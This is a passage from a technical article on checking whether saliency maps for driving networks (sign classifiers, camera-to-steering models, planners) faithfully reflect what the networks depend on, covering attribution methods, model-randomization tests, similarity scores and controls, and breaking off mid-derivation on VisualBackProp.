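# Testing Saliency Maps on Driving Networks with Randomization and Known Causes

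## Saliency maps on driving networks and why they need testing

A saliency map is a picture, or a list of scores, that is meant to show which parts of an input influenced a neural network's output. For a frame from a car's camera, it is usually a heat map laid over the image, which might be bright on the lane line and dark on the sky. An attribution method is the procedure that computes the map from a trained network and an input. Developers of driving systems use these maps to look for faults. They may also show them to an assessor as evidence that a network steers by the road rather than by something that happened to appear with the road in the training data. The maps are good evidence only if they match what the output depends on, and a map can look convincing even when it doesn't.

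### The networks

"Driving network" here means any learned model in a driving system. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) splits such systems into two families. A modular pipeline has separate software for perception, localization, planning and control. In end-to-end driving, a neural network makes the main driving decisions. Modular pipelines are easier to debug, since an engineer can often trace a bad manoeuvre back to a cause such as a missed detection. An end-to-end network has few intermediate outputs to inspect, which is largely why people want saliency maps for it.

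Traffic-sign classifiers, the simplest case, take a small image of a sign and output a score for each class, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". An object detector takes the whole frame and returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so every box can have its own saliency map. Camera-to-steering networks turn images into a steering angle, often with a speed or acceleration. ALVINN, an early example, used a shallow network to follow lanes on public roads, and NVIDIA later trained a large convolutional network to steer a commercial vehicle on highways and residential streets. Planners output a trajectory, typically as waypoints (future positions for the car) that a separate controller converts into steering and braking. Some planners instead output a cost map of where it is safe to drive, and a later step chooses the path.

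### How the attribution methods work

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is one number that the network computes from the input $x$, such as the score for "stop sign" or the steering angle, and $x_i$ is a single pixel value.

**Input gradient.** In a linear model, the weight on a pixel measures how much that pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated it near a given image $x_0$ by a linear function, using a first-order Taylor expansion:

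$$f(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

At each pixel, the map shows the largest size of $w$ over the three colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. This is narrower than the description in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which still calls the bright pixels the ones the network is "looking at".

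**Guided backpropagation.** Many networks contain ReLUs, units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. The ordinary gradient travels back through a ReLU only where the unit's forward input was positive. Springenberg and colleagues, in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), added a second condition, that the signal coming back must be positive too:

$$R_n = R_{n+1}\cdot \mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)\cdot \mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

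Here $X_n$ is the input to the ReLU, $R_{n+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. The pictures are much sharper, but they are no longer gradients of any function, and the paper calls the result an "imputed version". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the method cannot identify negative influence on the output.

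**Integrated gradients.** The plain gradient can miss an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero. Their remedy is to pick a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

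$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is called completeness. The baseline needs to be chosen with some care for driving networks. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any pixel that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, a fully black patch of tyre or shadow scores zero however much the output depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline on which the output is near zero, but there is no particular reason to expect a steering network to output zero, or "straight ahead", on a black frame.

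**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each feature map $A^k$ is a coarse grid of activations. The method averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

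$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches to the size of the image. A distant pedestrian may fill less than one cell. The quantity $f$ can be any differentiable output, not only a class score, so engineers can apply the method to steering.

**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Written as a score for the region $r$ under the square, this is

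$$O(r) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r})$$

where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the image with that region covered. One of their test images showed a car. The strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. So a picture of what excites a unit inside the network and a measurement of what moves the output had already come apart, on an ordinary photograph of a vehicle.

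**RISE.** One square at a time cannot reveal regions that matter only in combination. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered the image with thousands of random masks $M$ and averaged them, weighting each mask by the output it produced:

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\, M_{n,i}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $N$ is the number of masks. To make a mask, the method draws a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to avoid sharp edges, and shifts it by a random amount. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the score, leaving aside the smoothing, as the mean output over the masks that keep pixel $i$. RISE needs only the network's inputs and outputs, which *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, names as its primary advantage.

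**Kernel SHAP.** This method borrows from game theory the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a payout among players. The players are parts of the input, for images usually patches of neighbouring pixels, since the number of subsets doubles with every part added. With $F$ the set of all $m$ parts and $f(S)$ the expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known, part $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

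which is the average change that $i$ brings over every order in which the parts could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted linear regression recovers the same values. It samples subsets, records the output for each, and fits one coefficient per part, with the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|S|}\,|S|\,(m-|S|)}$$

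To fill in the missing parts, implementations commonly assume that the parts are independent of one another. This assumption fits road scenes poorly, because a car comes with its shadow, and a lane line on the left usually comes with one on the right.

**Attention weights.** A transformer divides the image into tokens, roughly one per patch, and each attention layer computes how much every token draws on every other. If $A^{k}_{ij}$ is the weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ in attention head $k$, then averaging over the $H$ heads and the $N$ drawing tokens leaves one number per patch:

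$$\bar{A}_j = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i,k} A^{k}_{ij}$$

Some driving papers enlarge the attention weights and lay them over the frame. This map takes the least computation, because the network computes the weights anyway. It is also the least direct, because it is made without differentiating the output or changing the input. When Tampuu and colleagues surveyed end-to-end driving, attention was still one of the main methods of explanation, alongside VisualBackProp, a fast heuristic for finding the pixels that influence steering. They found no notable use of plain gradients.

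### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is faithful if it agrees with what the network's output depends on. It is plausible if it agrees with what a person thinks should matter, whether or not the network uses it.

Suppose a camera-to-steering network was trained on roads where a guardrail always ran parallel to the lane line. Either one is enough to predict the steering angle, and the network came to rely on the guardrail. Suppose also that the attribution method tends to highlight strong edges, and that fresh white paint makes the lane line the strongest edge in the frame. The saliency map then highlights the lane line, which is plausible but wrong. An engineer who sees the map concludes that the car is following its lane and approves the network, but the car runs wide on the first stretch of road without a guardrail. A faithful map would have highlighted the guardrail, which would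 have looked like a malfunction but shown the engineer what the network relied on.

Many published evaluations score saliency maps on plausibility. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a network may well recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, in which case a map that correctly marks the road loses points. Their paper still reports the pointing game for completeness, alongside scores from deleting and inserting pixels. *Explaining What Machines See* commends the smooth maps of RISE as more consistent with human explanation, which concerns only their plausibility.

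### Readable maps on request: CIL++

*Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that even when the driving model CIL++ "drives perfectly", its activation maps are "far from human-readable". CIL++ takes images from three forward-facing cameras, the car's speed and a navigation command, passes them through a convolutional network and then a four-layer transformer, and outputs steering and acceleration.

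They set out to fix this in training. The CARLA driving simulator knows what every pixel shows and how far away it is, so they could generate masks of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 metres of the car, or 40 metres in towns with multi-lane roads. The choice of classes rests, as they acknowledge, on assumptions about where a regular driver's focus lies. They then added a term to the training loss that penalises the distance between the mask $M$, scaled to sum to one, and the averaged attention $\bar{A}$ of the last layer. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the loss is

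$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + 10\sum_j M_j \log\frac{M_j}{\bar{A}_j}$$

With 14 hours of training data, the guided network completed 79.33% of routes in an unfamiliar town, compared with 41.33% for the original network. With 55 hours, the figures were 73.33% and 70.00%, a gap smaller than the spread between repeated driving tests, although the score for avoiding infractions still improved from 0.51 to 0.70. In one scene where a pedestrian comes into the car's path, both networks brake correctly, but only the guided network's attention map highlights the relevant objects in a way that a person can follow.

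This looks like a real gain for training a driving network on little data, but it is much weaker as evidence that the attention weights explain the network's actions. The loss trained the attention weights to resemble the masks, so the resemblance mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. A high weight on the pedestrian's patch also doesn't mean that the pedestrian's pixels caused the braking. By the last layer each token already mixes information from other parts of the scene, and the network averages all the tokens, heavily attended or not, before it computes an action. The better driving is some reason to think that the extra loss made the network use the marked objects more, but the loss could also have helped in other ways, such as by stabilising training when data were scarce.

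The original network is just as hard to interpret. Perhaps it braked because of the pedestrian, and the attention map was wrong not to highlight the pedestrian. Or it braked because of some other cue, and the untidy map was roughly right. Erasing the pedestrian from the frame and checking whether the brake output changes would help separate these cases for both networks. Porres and colleagues report no such test.

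### Why no one can label the correct map

A map drawn by a careful driver is not a reliable standard for judging saliency methods, because a person can label where the pedestrian is but cannot tell from the image what the network's output depends on. Tampuu and colleagues describe a hidden car at night that a network could infer from its headlights reflecting off other objects. If the network used that cue, the correct map would highlight the reflection, for example on a patch of wall, which hardly any annotator would mark.

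The mathematics gives no unique answer either. Wang and colleagues note that an attribution method must find a score for every input feature from a single output, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Extra axioms narrow the choice but don't always settle it. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation gives each variable half. Even though the function is fully known, they find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Real networks add a further difficulty, because the fault behind an odd-looking map may lie in the network or in the attribution method, and the map alone does not show which.

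Testers therefore compare the map with something they can establish independently about what the network's output depends on. They can replace the network's weights with random values or train it on shuffled labels. This alters what the output depends on, so a map that stays the same did not reflect that dependence. They can also plant a cue that predicts the right action in synthetic training scenes, then check that the network has learned to use it. Or they can edit the input, for example by removing one parked van while keeping the rest of the frame fixed, and measure how much the steering changes. The edited frame has to be a believable road scene. Otherwise, the output may change simply because the network was never trained on such an image.

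## Choosing the output to explain and the way to compare maps

All of these tests compare a saliency map with another map or with a measured change in the output. The result can depend on choices that have little to do with the network: which output the map explains, what replaces a removed object, which formula scores the similarity, and which controls are included. These choices are best made before looking at any maps, because a different choice can turn a pass into a fail.

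### The number to explain

For a traffic-sign classifier, the usual choice is the raw score for one class. The probability computed from it is less suitable because it also changes when a rival class's score changes. A class score has a natural reference point at the boundary where the decision flips, but a steering angle has no such boundary. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that whoever asks for the explanation should therefore state a reference value. Their example is an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900. Both bidders get roughly half the credit when explaining why the item sold for 1,100 rather than nothing, but only the higher bidder gets credit when explaining why the price exceeded the seller's base price of 1,000.

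A saliency map for steering depends on which steering angle the output is compared with. Suppose a car comes to a left-hand bend with a van parked on the right, and the network steers 8° to the left. Without the van it would steer 6°, and on a straight, empty road it would steer 0°. To explain why the network steers left, we compare 8° with 0°. If the effects of the bend and the van add, the bend scores 6° and the van 2°, so the map is brightest on the bend. To explain why it steers by that amount, we can instead compare 8° with the 6° that is normal for this bend. The van then scores 2° and the bend 0°. Both maps are faithful, but a tester who expected a bright lane line would wrongly fail the second map because it marks only the van.

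The second map requires a baseline frame on which the network steers 6°, such as the same bend without the van. Subtracting 6° from the output isn't enough, because a constant doesn't change the gradient. Many frames would give 6°, and each could produce a different map. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over several, which reduces the bias from picking one but takes more computation. They also prefer methods whose scores sum to the explained difference, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, because the scores then keep the unit of the output. A plain gradient gives degrees per unit of pixel brightness, which is hard to compare with a measured change in steering.

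Some driving papers use the procedure for explaining classifiers without adapting it. *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) acknowledges that steering is a regression problem but applies Grad-CAM unchanged. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) backpropagates from the "max score" of the output. Taking the maximum has no effect when steering is the only output. In a network that outputs both steering and acceleration, the map would explain whichever value was larger.

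The sign of the output matters because Grad-CAM keeps only the regions that push the explained number up. If positive angles mean left, the map for a right-hand bend shows what was pushing the car left and leaves out why it turned right. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations also discard negative gradients earlier, while averaging gradients into weights. *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2023), which deals with estimating an object's rotation, replaces the average with the square root of the summed squared gradients. This captures influence in both directions but doesn't distinguish between them. For steering, it seems better to make separate maps for $f$ and $-f$ and keep both.

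Each output of a network also needs its own map. In *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021), Grad-CAM maps for the control outputs highlight regions such as the centre line, while maps for the same network's traffic-light prediction highlight the light, sometimes with its pole, so a map for the traffic-light output is not evidence of why the car braked.

### Reducing a trajectory to one number

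*TuringPAI* (2026) presents integrated-gradients maps for the planned trajectory across seven camera views and compares two versions of its model by eye. A trajectory has many coordinates, while integrated gradients explains one number at a time, so anyone making such a map has to reduce the trajectory first. Planned speed, taken from the spacing of the waypoints, is suitable for questions about braking. The sideways offset of a chosen waypoint is suitable for questions about the path. A tester can also use the distance between the trajectory $P(x)$ planned from the original frame and the one planned from an altered frame $x'$:

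$$D(x') = \lVert P(x') - P(x) \rVert_2$$

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to explain a multi-camera planner. The distance conveniently covers the whole plan, but it combines changes in speed with changes in path. Suppose the last waypoint was 30 metres ahead, and erasing an object moves it to 27 metres ahead and half a metre to the left. The distance at that waypoint is $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 3.04$ metres, nearly all of it from the change in speed. If the half metre determines whether the car clips a cyclist, the tester should score the lateral offset separately.

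Distance also has no sign. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses the absolute change in output for regression, since masking an important input can move the prediction either way. This is reasonable for ranking how much each object matters, but it can't explain why the network turned left rather than right. Distance also doesn't work with a plain gradient. $D$ is at its minimum of zero at the original frame, so the gradient of $D^2$ there is zero at every pixel and the map is blank. Distance is better suited to occlusion and other methods that remove part of the input.

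### What stands for absence

Integrated-gradients scores sum to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline, so a tester who chooses a baseline also chooses the reference value, even if unintentionally. Finding and recording that value takes one forward pass.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero. Black is also a problem in occlusion tests, because a black rectangle on a road may resemble a pothole, a deep shadow or a dark vehicle, and the network may respond to that instead of to the object's absence.

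In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, with patches from a blurred copy. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image differs less from normal images. It removes small objects well, but a lorry that fills a third of the frame is still a large mass of the same colour after a 15-pixel blur.

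**Mean image.** *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022), a study of time series, filled gaps with mean values because these are less likely to produce an input unlike the data. But when a camera is fixed to a car, the mean frame shows a faint road with a horizon. Integrated gradients then explains how the scene differs from a typical one, so road surface that looks as it usually does gets a low score even if the network depends on it.

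Inpainting software fills the gap with plausible scenery, such as empty road where the van stood. Engineers usually want to know what the car would do if the van were not there, and inpainting comes closest to testing that. The software may invent a kerb or leave the van's shadow behind, so someone has to check the edited frames.

Binder and colleagues point out that different local modifications give different measurements. For driving, inpainting looks like the best default when the question is about an object. Repeating the test with blur shows whether the result depends on how the region is filled.

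### Scoring the similarity of two maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomization tests and compared maps with four scores: Spearman rank correlation with and without absolute values, structural similarity, and the correlation of gradient histograms.

**Spearman rank correlation** ranks the pixels or regions of each map from lowest score to highest and then correlates the ranks. With $n$ regions, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of region $i$,

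$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Take four regions of a road scene, with scores $(+4, -3, +2, -1)$ in map A and $(-4, +3, -2, +1)$ in map B. The ranks are $(4, 1, 3, 2)$ and $(1, 4, 2, 3)$, so the squared differences are 9, 9, 1 and 1, which sum to 20:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{4 \times 15} = -1$$

With absolute values, both maps become $(4, 3, 2, 1)$, so every rank difference is zero and the correlation is $+1$. If the scores are in degrees and positive means left, map A sums to 2° left of the reference and map B to 2° right of it. The absolute correlation is therefore perfect even though the networks steer in opposite directions and every region has opposite effects in the two networks. It is still a fair way to test whether two maps mark the same places, but for steering, the signed correlation should come first.

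Absolute values cause a second problem when both maps contain many zeros, as Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, showed. Two integrated-gradients maps made with a black baseline share a zero at every black pixel of the frame, whatever the networks are. Suppose a fraction $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest hold unrelated positive numbers. The zeros tie for the lowest ranks, and for a large image the correlation works out to roughly

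$$\rho \approx \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

At $z = 0.5$ the correlation is 0.86, consistent with Sundararajan and Taly's simulation, which gave a value greater than 0.8. At $z = 0.8$, about the share of black pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it is 0.98. Even a blacked-out strip over the car's bonnet that covers a fifth of the frame would produce a correlation of 0.48. Sundararajan and Taly propose computing the correlation only on pixels that differ from the baseline.

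**Structural similarity (SSIM)** slides a small window over both maps and compares what it covers. For a window with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, and covariance $v_{AB}$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over windows. Adebayo and colleagues scaled the maps to lie between −1 and 1 and used a window of 5 pixels. If both maps are blank in a window, such as one over the sky, only the constants remain and the window scores a perfect 1. If a patch is positive throughout in one map and the exact negative in the other, both fractions can be negative, which makes their product positive even though the maps are opposites there.

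Noise, by contrast, lowers SSIM. Pixel noise has no covariance with anything, so the second fraction shrinks to $c_2/(c_2 + v_A + v_B)$, which is close to zero. Binder and colleagues conclude that a noisy attribution method gets a low SSIM after randomization whether or not it reflects the network. Coarse maps have the opposite problem. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) attributes some of the similarity between Grad-CAM maps before and after randomization to their low resolution. A similarity score can therefore help show whether randomization affected the map, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass, and Binder and colleagues advise against this use.

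**Correlation of gradient histograms (HOG)** compares outlines. The gradients here are changes in brightness across the map, not the network's gradients. Software divides each map into cells, 16 by 16 pixels in the work of Adebayo and colleagues. It adds up the strength of the edges in each direction within each cell, joins the totals into one list per map, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists. In the common version, which treats opposite directions as the same, reversing every sign in a map leaves its list unchanged. HOG can therefore show that two maps trace the same car, but not whether both maps show the car pushing the steering the same way.

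### Controls

A similarity of 0.6 means little without the score of a worthless map for comparison. The easiest control is a **random map**. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero. But zero is too low a reference score for methods that multiply by the input. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied each digit image by two different random vectors, without using a trained network, and found an average absolute rank correlation of 0.42 on the non-black pixels. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran integrated gradients on an image classifier while randomizing its weights. Leaving out the input-minus-baseline factor cut the SSIM almost in half. They recommend comparing maps with and without that factor.

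An **edge detector** uses neither the network nor the training data. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. It is a demanding control for road images because lane lines, kerbs and vehicle outlines are all strong edges. If an attribution method predicts the effect of removing an object no better than the edge detector does, the tester has no reason to think its maps reveal anything about the network.

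A **centre-weighted map** is a control that does not even depend on the image. It can be a smooth blob placed where the road usually meets the horizon. Many saliency maps for driving networks are bright there, so this control shows how much of a good score comes from that brightness alone.

Any method with a random component also needs a **repeat run**. RISE draws random masks and Kernel SHAP samples subsets, so their maps vary from run to run. The size of the difference between two runs on the same network and frame is the noise floor. Repeat runs don't measure the added variation from retraining the network with another seed.

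Some driving models are themselves random and produce several candidate trajectories for one frame. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects from 210 scenes and measures how far the mean trajectory moves. It rejects the common practice of scoring the closest of $K$ candidates, because one candidate may land near the original by chance and make an influential object look harmless. But if half the candidates pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean goes straight through it, so a tester should look at the individual candidates as well. The tester should also run the unaltered frame twice to see how far the mean moves when nothing is removed.

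### Fixed layouts and neighbouring frames

The object in a web photograph can be almost anywhere, but frames from a camera fixed to a car share a layout, with sky at the top, road at the bottom, the vanishing point near the middle and perhaps the same strip of bonnet. Attribution methods tend to give these areas similar scores each time, so even maps of unrelated frames correlate. The tester can measure this effect by pairing each map with one from a different drive and scoring those pairs as well. If the mismatched pairs average 0.60, a score of 0.65 between maps from a trained and a randomized network mostly reflects this shared layout, and the difference of 0.05 is more informative than either score.

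Video makes a small test look large. At 30 frames a second, one frame is nearly a copy of the last, and so is its map. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. With $k$ clips of $m$ frames each, and a correlation $r$ between the scores of frames in the same clip, the number of independent frames that would carry as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

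For 40 clips of 200 frames each, with a within-clip correlation of $r = 0.9$, the 8,000 frames give about as much information as 44 independent frames. An error bar calculated as if all 8,000 were independent is about 13 times too narrow.

The unit of sampling should therefore be the clip. The tester averages the score within each clip, then repeatedly draws whole clips at random with replacement, recomputes the overall average each time, and takes the error bar from the spread of these averages. Yang and colleagues resampled whole scenes and also kept scenes intact when they split the data for fitting and testing. Clips from the same stretch of road on the same day may also need to stay together, since they share weather, light and often parked cars.

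## The model-randomization test

The model-randomization test compares maps of the same frames before and after a tester replaces some or all of the network's weights with random values. An engineer can't use a map to find a fault in the weights if the map would look the same with any weights.

### Procedure

The tester picks frames from many clips, then saves the trained network's output and map for each frame. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in three ways:

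1. **Full randomization** replaces every weight in the network at once, including the biases and the variables of normalization layers.
2. **Cascading randomization** replaces the output layer first and leaves it random, then replaces the layer below it, and continues down to the input.
3. **Single-layer randomization** replaces one layer while the others keep their trained values, then restores it and moves on to the next.

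Full randomization is quick, but it shows only that the map depends on some of the weights. The other two versions show which layers it depends on. This matters because a fault could be in any layer. Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one. A single draw can be unrepresentative, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated each stage ten times.

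At every stage, the tester should record the network's output on each frame as well as the map. If the output hardly changed, a faithful map shouldn't change much either. This could easily happen with steering. If the units that feed the output layer all vary mainly with the curvature of the road, almost any random mixture of them will too, so the new output may be little more than the old steering angle multiplied by a constant. If the constant is negative, a faithful map keeps its shape and reverses its signs. When the correlation between the old and new steering angles is near +1 or −1, the tester should randomize further layers before judging the map.

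The map is also worth saving before any rescaling. If random weights shrink the steering output a thousandfold, a gradient map typically shrinks with it, but rescaling hides this change. The tester then computes the similarity scores, with and without signs, and compares them with the scores for repeat runs and for pairs of maps from different drives.

### Results on image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues applied the cascade to Inception v3, their largest network, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and randomized it in 17 stages. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens a Grad-CAM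 map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map. Randomizing single layers gave much the same result.

One of their examples is closer to steering because the network outputs a quantity instead of a class. They trained an Inception v4 network to estimate a child's age in months from a bone X-ray. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights.

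For integrated gradients, the result depends on the similarity measure. In a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. In the SSIM plot for Inception v3, its similarity stayed high, as it did for the two methods that failed, probably because Grad-CAM's maps are so coarse.

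Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that integrated gradients can behave differently on text. They randomized BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The median similarity between the words' original and new integrated-gradients scores was near zero, even with the input factor included. BERT represents each word by many numbers, each with its own score. The researchers summed these scores to get one per word, and positive and negative scores tended to cancel. A planner that reads a list of nearby vehicles, each described by several numbers, may behave more like BERT than like a camera network if the tester sums the scores for each vehicle.

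### Why some maps show edges with any weights

Adebayo and colleagues explain part of this with a very small network, which applies one filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. For a single row of pixels and a filter with three weights, the gradient at pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} a_{j-k}\, w_k$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the ReLU at position $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform part of the image, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. It changes only where some ReLUs switch, which tends to happen at edges.

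Take a row that crosses from asphalt with brightness 1 to white paint with brightness 10, and an arbitrary filter $(2, -3, 2)$. On plain asphalt the filter gives 1 and on plain paint 10, so the ReLUs are on. At the first paint pixel it gives $2 - 30 + 20 = -8$, and that ReLU is off. The gradient along the row is then

$$1,\; 1,\; -1,\; 4,\; -1,\; 1,\; 1$$

The map marks the edge of the lane line, although the filter has had no training and the network has no task.

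In a deep network, the plain gradient multiplies such patterns by signals from the layers above. These signals can be positive or negative, so random upper weights scramble the map. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals at every ReLU. Each patch of the image then receives, roughly, a sum of the filters that responded to it, all with positive weights. A filter responds strongly to patches that resemble it, so the sum resembles the patch whatever the upper layers contain. The first layer of a trained network responds largely to edges and colour contrasts, so the result looks like a line drawing. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which Nie, Zhang and Patel similarly conclude that guided backpropagation partially recovers the input.

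Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can lose the upper layers in another way. It starts with the output's score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, analysed a version that passes back only positive contributions. If $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, unit $i$ receives

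$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ji}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{jk}h_k]^+}\, R_j$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\gamma^T$. For any vector $v$ arriving from the upper layers,

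$$Cv = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

so $v$ can change only the size and overall sign of the map. Rescaling the map removes the size.

This can happen within a few layers. Suppose there are two regions, and each layer passes 60% of a region's relevance straight back and 40% to the other region. One output starts with relevance $(1, 0)$ and another with $(0, 1)$. After one layer, the relevances are $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. After three layers, they are $(0.504, 0.496)$ and $(0.496, 0.504)$, so the two outputs have almost the same map even though they depended on different regions.

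Sixt and colleagues found this effect in VGG-16, a common image classifier, where the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph were nearly identical. They tested eight modified backpropagation methods, and only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during backpropagation. When they removed this interaction, its maps also stopped depending on the later layers. Convolutional layers lose the information more slowly than fully connected ones because each unit connects only to its neighbours.

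### VisualBackProp on PilotNet

NVIDIA built an attribution method for steering networks. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a debugging tool that could run in real time in a test car. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) applies it to PilotNet, the company's camera-to-steering network. PilotNet has a fixed normalization layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, and outputs the inverse of the car's turning radius.

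VisualBackProp first averages all the feature maps in each convolutional layer. Call the average for layer $l$ $\bar{A}_l$. The method enlarges the average of the fifth layer to the size of the fourth, multiplies the two pixel by pixel, enlarges the product to the size of the third layer, and continues down to the image:

$$M_5 = \bar{A}_5, \qquad M_{l-1} = U_l(M_l)\odot \bar{A}_{l-1} \quad (l = 5, 4, 3, 2)$$

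The enlargement step $U_l$ uses the filter size and stride of layer $l$, with all weights set to one. The final map is $U_1(M_1)$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A region is bright if it produced strong activations in every layer.

What follows is a derivation from the published algorithm, and no experiment is needed to establish it. Let $\theta_c$ be the weights of the convolutional layers and $\theta_d$ those of the fully connected layers. The steering output is

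$$f(x) = g\big(A_5(x;\theta_c);\,\theta_d\big)$$

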